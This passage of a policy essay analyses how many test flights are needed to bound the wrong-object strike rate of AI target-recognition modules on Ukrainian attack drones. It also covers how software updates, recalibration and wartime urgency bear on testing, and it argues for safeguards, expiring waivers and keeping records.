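If a drone strikes the wrong object at a true rate *r*, the chance of no such strike in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, this chance must fall below 5 percent, which takes 299 trials without a wrong-object strike. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent or more takes 2,995. The table assumes 20 flights a day and that each flight destroys a drone worth $448, the price of Vyriy's model with TFL-1.

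| Wrong-object rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failure | Time | Cost of drones | Wrong-object strikes among 50,000 drones at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 3 days | $26,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 15 days | $134,000 | 500 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 150 days | $1.3 million | 50 |

An army that buys a module by the tens of thousands can afford even the test in the last row. Three thousand drones are about 1.5 percent of what Ukraine used in a month in 2025, and testers could fly many of them without explosives and reuse them. A small company with one promising product would find the test much harder to afford.

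By this standard, the Ukrainian test of September 2026 was very small. Each company could have made at most three flights, and even three without a wrong-object strike would rule out only wrong-object strike rates above 63 percent. The ministry also didn't report what the drones that missed had hit.

A zero-failure test can also often reject modules that meet the standard. A module with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent standard, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, it would pass about three times in four. The army could plan in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need 473 trials.

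The 299 trials must be independent. Flying at the same truck in the same field on the same afternoon 299 times mostly repeats one experiment. The trials have to include traffic, similar vehicles, trees that hide the target, poor light and rain, in roughly the proportions that crews meet at the front. Even then, the result applies only to that mix of conditions, and a module that fails in less than 1 percent of attacks overall could still fail in 5 percent of attacks on busy roads. Testing open country, woods, villages and main roads separately to the same standard would take 299 trials each, or 1,196 in all.

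Recorded video can supply thousands of cheap trials, and the U.S. Department of Defense wants automated tools such as simulation used whenever feasible. But a recording doesn't respond to steering. If the software drifts slightly left, a real drone turns left and its camera view changes, while the recording plays on unchanged. Replayed video is therefore useful for rejecting bad software early, but it is weaker evidence that the software will fly a drone to the correct truck.

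Testers should also report how often the drone abandons an attack. Software that abandoned every attack would never strike the wrong object, so a low error rate is hard to interpret without the number of correct strikes.

### What happens when the software changes

The trial results apply only to the version tested. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so they can retrain them quickly, and that target recognition needs continuous updates to keep up with enemy evasion methods. If a company released an update every week, the tested version would be two updates out of date by the end of a 15-day test and about 21 by the end of a 150-day test.

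As Small Wars Journal points out, armies built their rules for buying and maintaining weapons around hardware and did not allow for an update a week later that greatly expands what a weapon can do. The U.S. Department of Defense directive, however, requires tests after an update to check that it has not degraded critical safety features, and extra tests for any new operating state. It also calls for algorithms that developers can reprogram rapidly. Both requirements are reasonable, but meeting one makes it harder to meet the other.

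Keeping the simplest safeguards separate from the software that changes most can ease the conflict. If the clock and the rule against attacking without a pilot's mark run in their own small program, a new recognition model needn't void that program's tests. The abstention threshold can't be protected this way, because a retrained model may score the same picture higher or lower, and the old threshold of 0.9 may then correspond to a different probability. The threshold therefore needs to be recalibrated after every retraining.

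Results can also become invalid while the software stays the same, for example because snow falls or the enemy repaints its trucks. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* proposes continuously checking whether the probabilities a classifier assigns still match actual outcomes, so that users notice such changes. A drone unit could do this only if it learned the true outcome of enough attacks, which is another reason to keep the record.

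An army could release an urgent update in stages. After 59 clean flights, which take about three days, units could use it on roads with no civilian traffic. They could use it elsewhere once the remaining 240 flights were complete. But if the front line moves or a unit gets new orders, soldiers might use the provisional version in a village because it is the one they have.

### The cost of waiting

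The wartime objection is that delay also kills people. CSIS describes removing soldiers from direct combat as an "existential necessity" for Ukraine. While an improved module is held back for test flights, trucks it could have destroyed keep delivering ammunition, and pilots have to fly extra missions within range of Russian weapons.

This is a serious argument, and the abstention calculation helps show how far it goes. Suppose an update would raise the hit rate from 40 to 60 percent. Each attack then gains 0.2*B* on average. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the gain disappears once the update adds more than 2.2 wrong-object strikes per 100 attacks. Assuming the old version made almost no such strikes, the army could rule out a rate that high with 134 clean flights, or about a week of testing. Insisting on 2,995 flights before any use would probably lose more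 lives than it saved. But skipping the week of testing would risk using an update that does more harm than good, because nobody would have measured its rate of wrong-object strikes.

The objection is weakest against safeguards that take almost no time. A pilot can look along the road before locking on, a commander can set a time limit, and software can save the image at the moment of lock, all without delaying deliveries to the front. Ukraine also has its own reasons to want these safeguards, since many of these attacks take place over occupied Ukrainian territory, where the civilians on the road are mostly its citizens.

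Exceptions will still be necessary. The American directive allows waivers for urgent military need, which a country under invasion could claim every day. Small Wars Journal warns that forces in an intense war may gradually normalise practices that policymakers are still trying to regulate. Each waiver should therefore name the software version and area it covers, and expire on a fixed date unless someone senior renews it.
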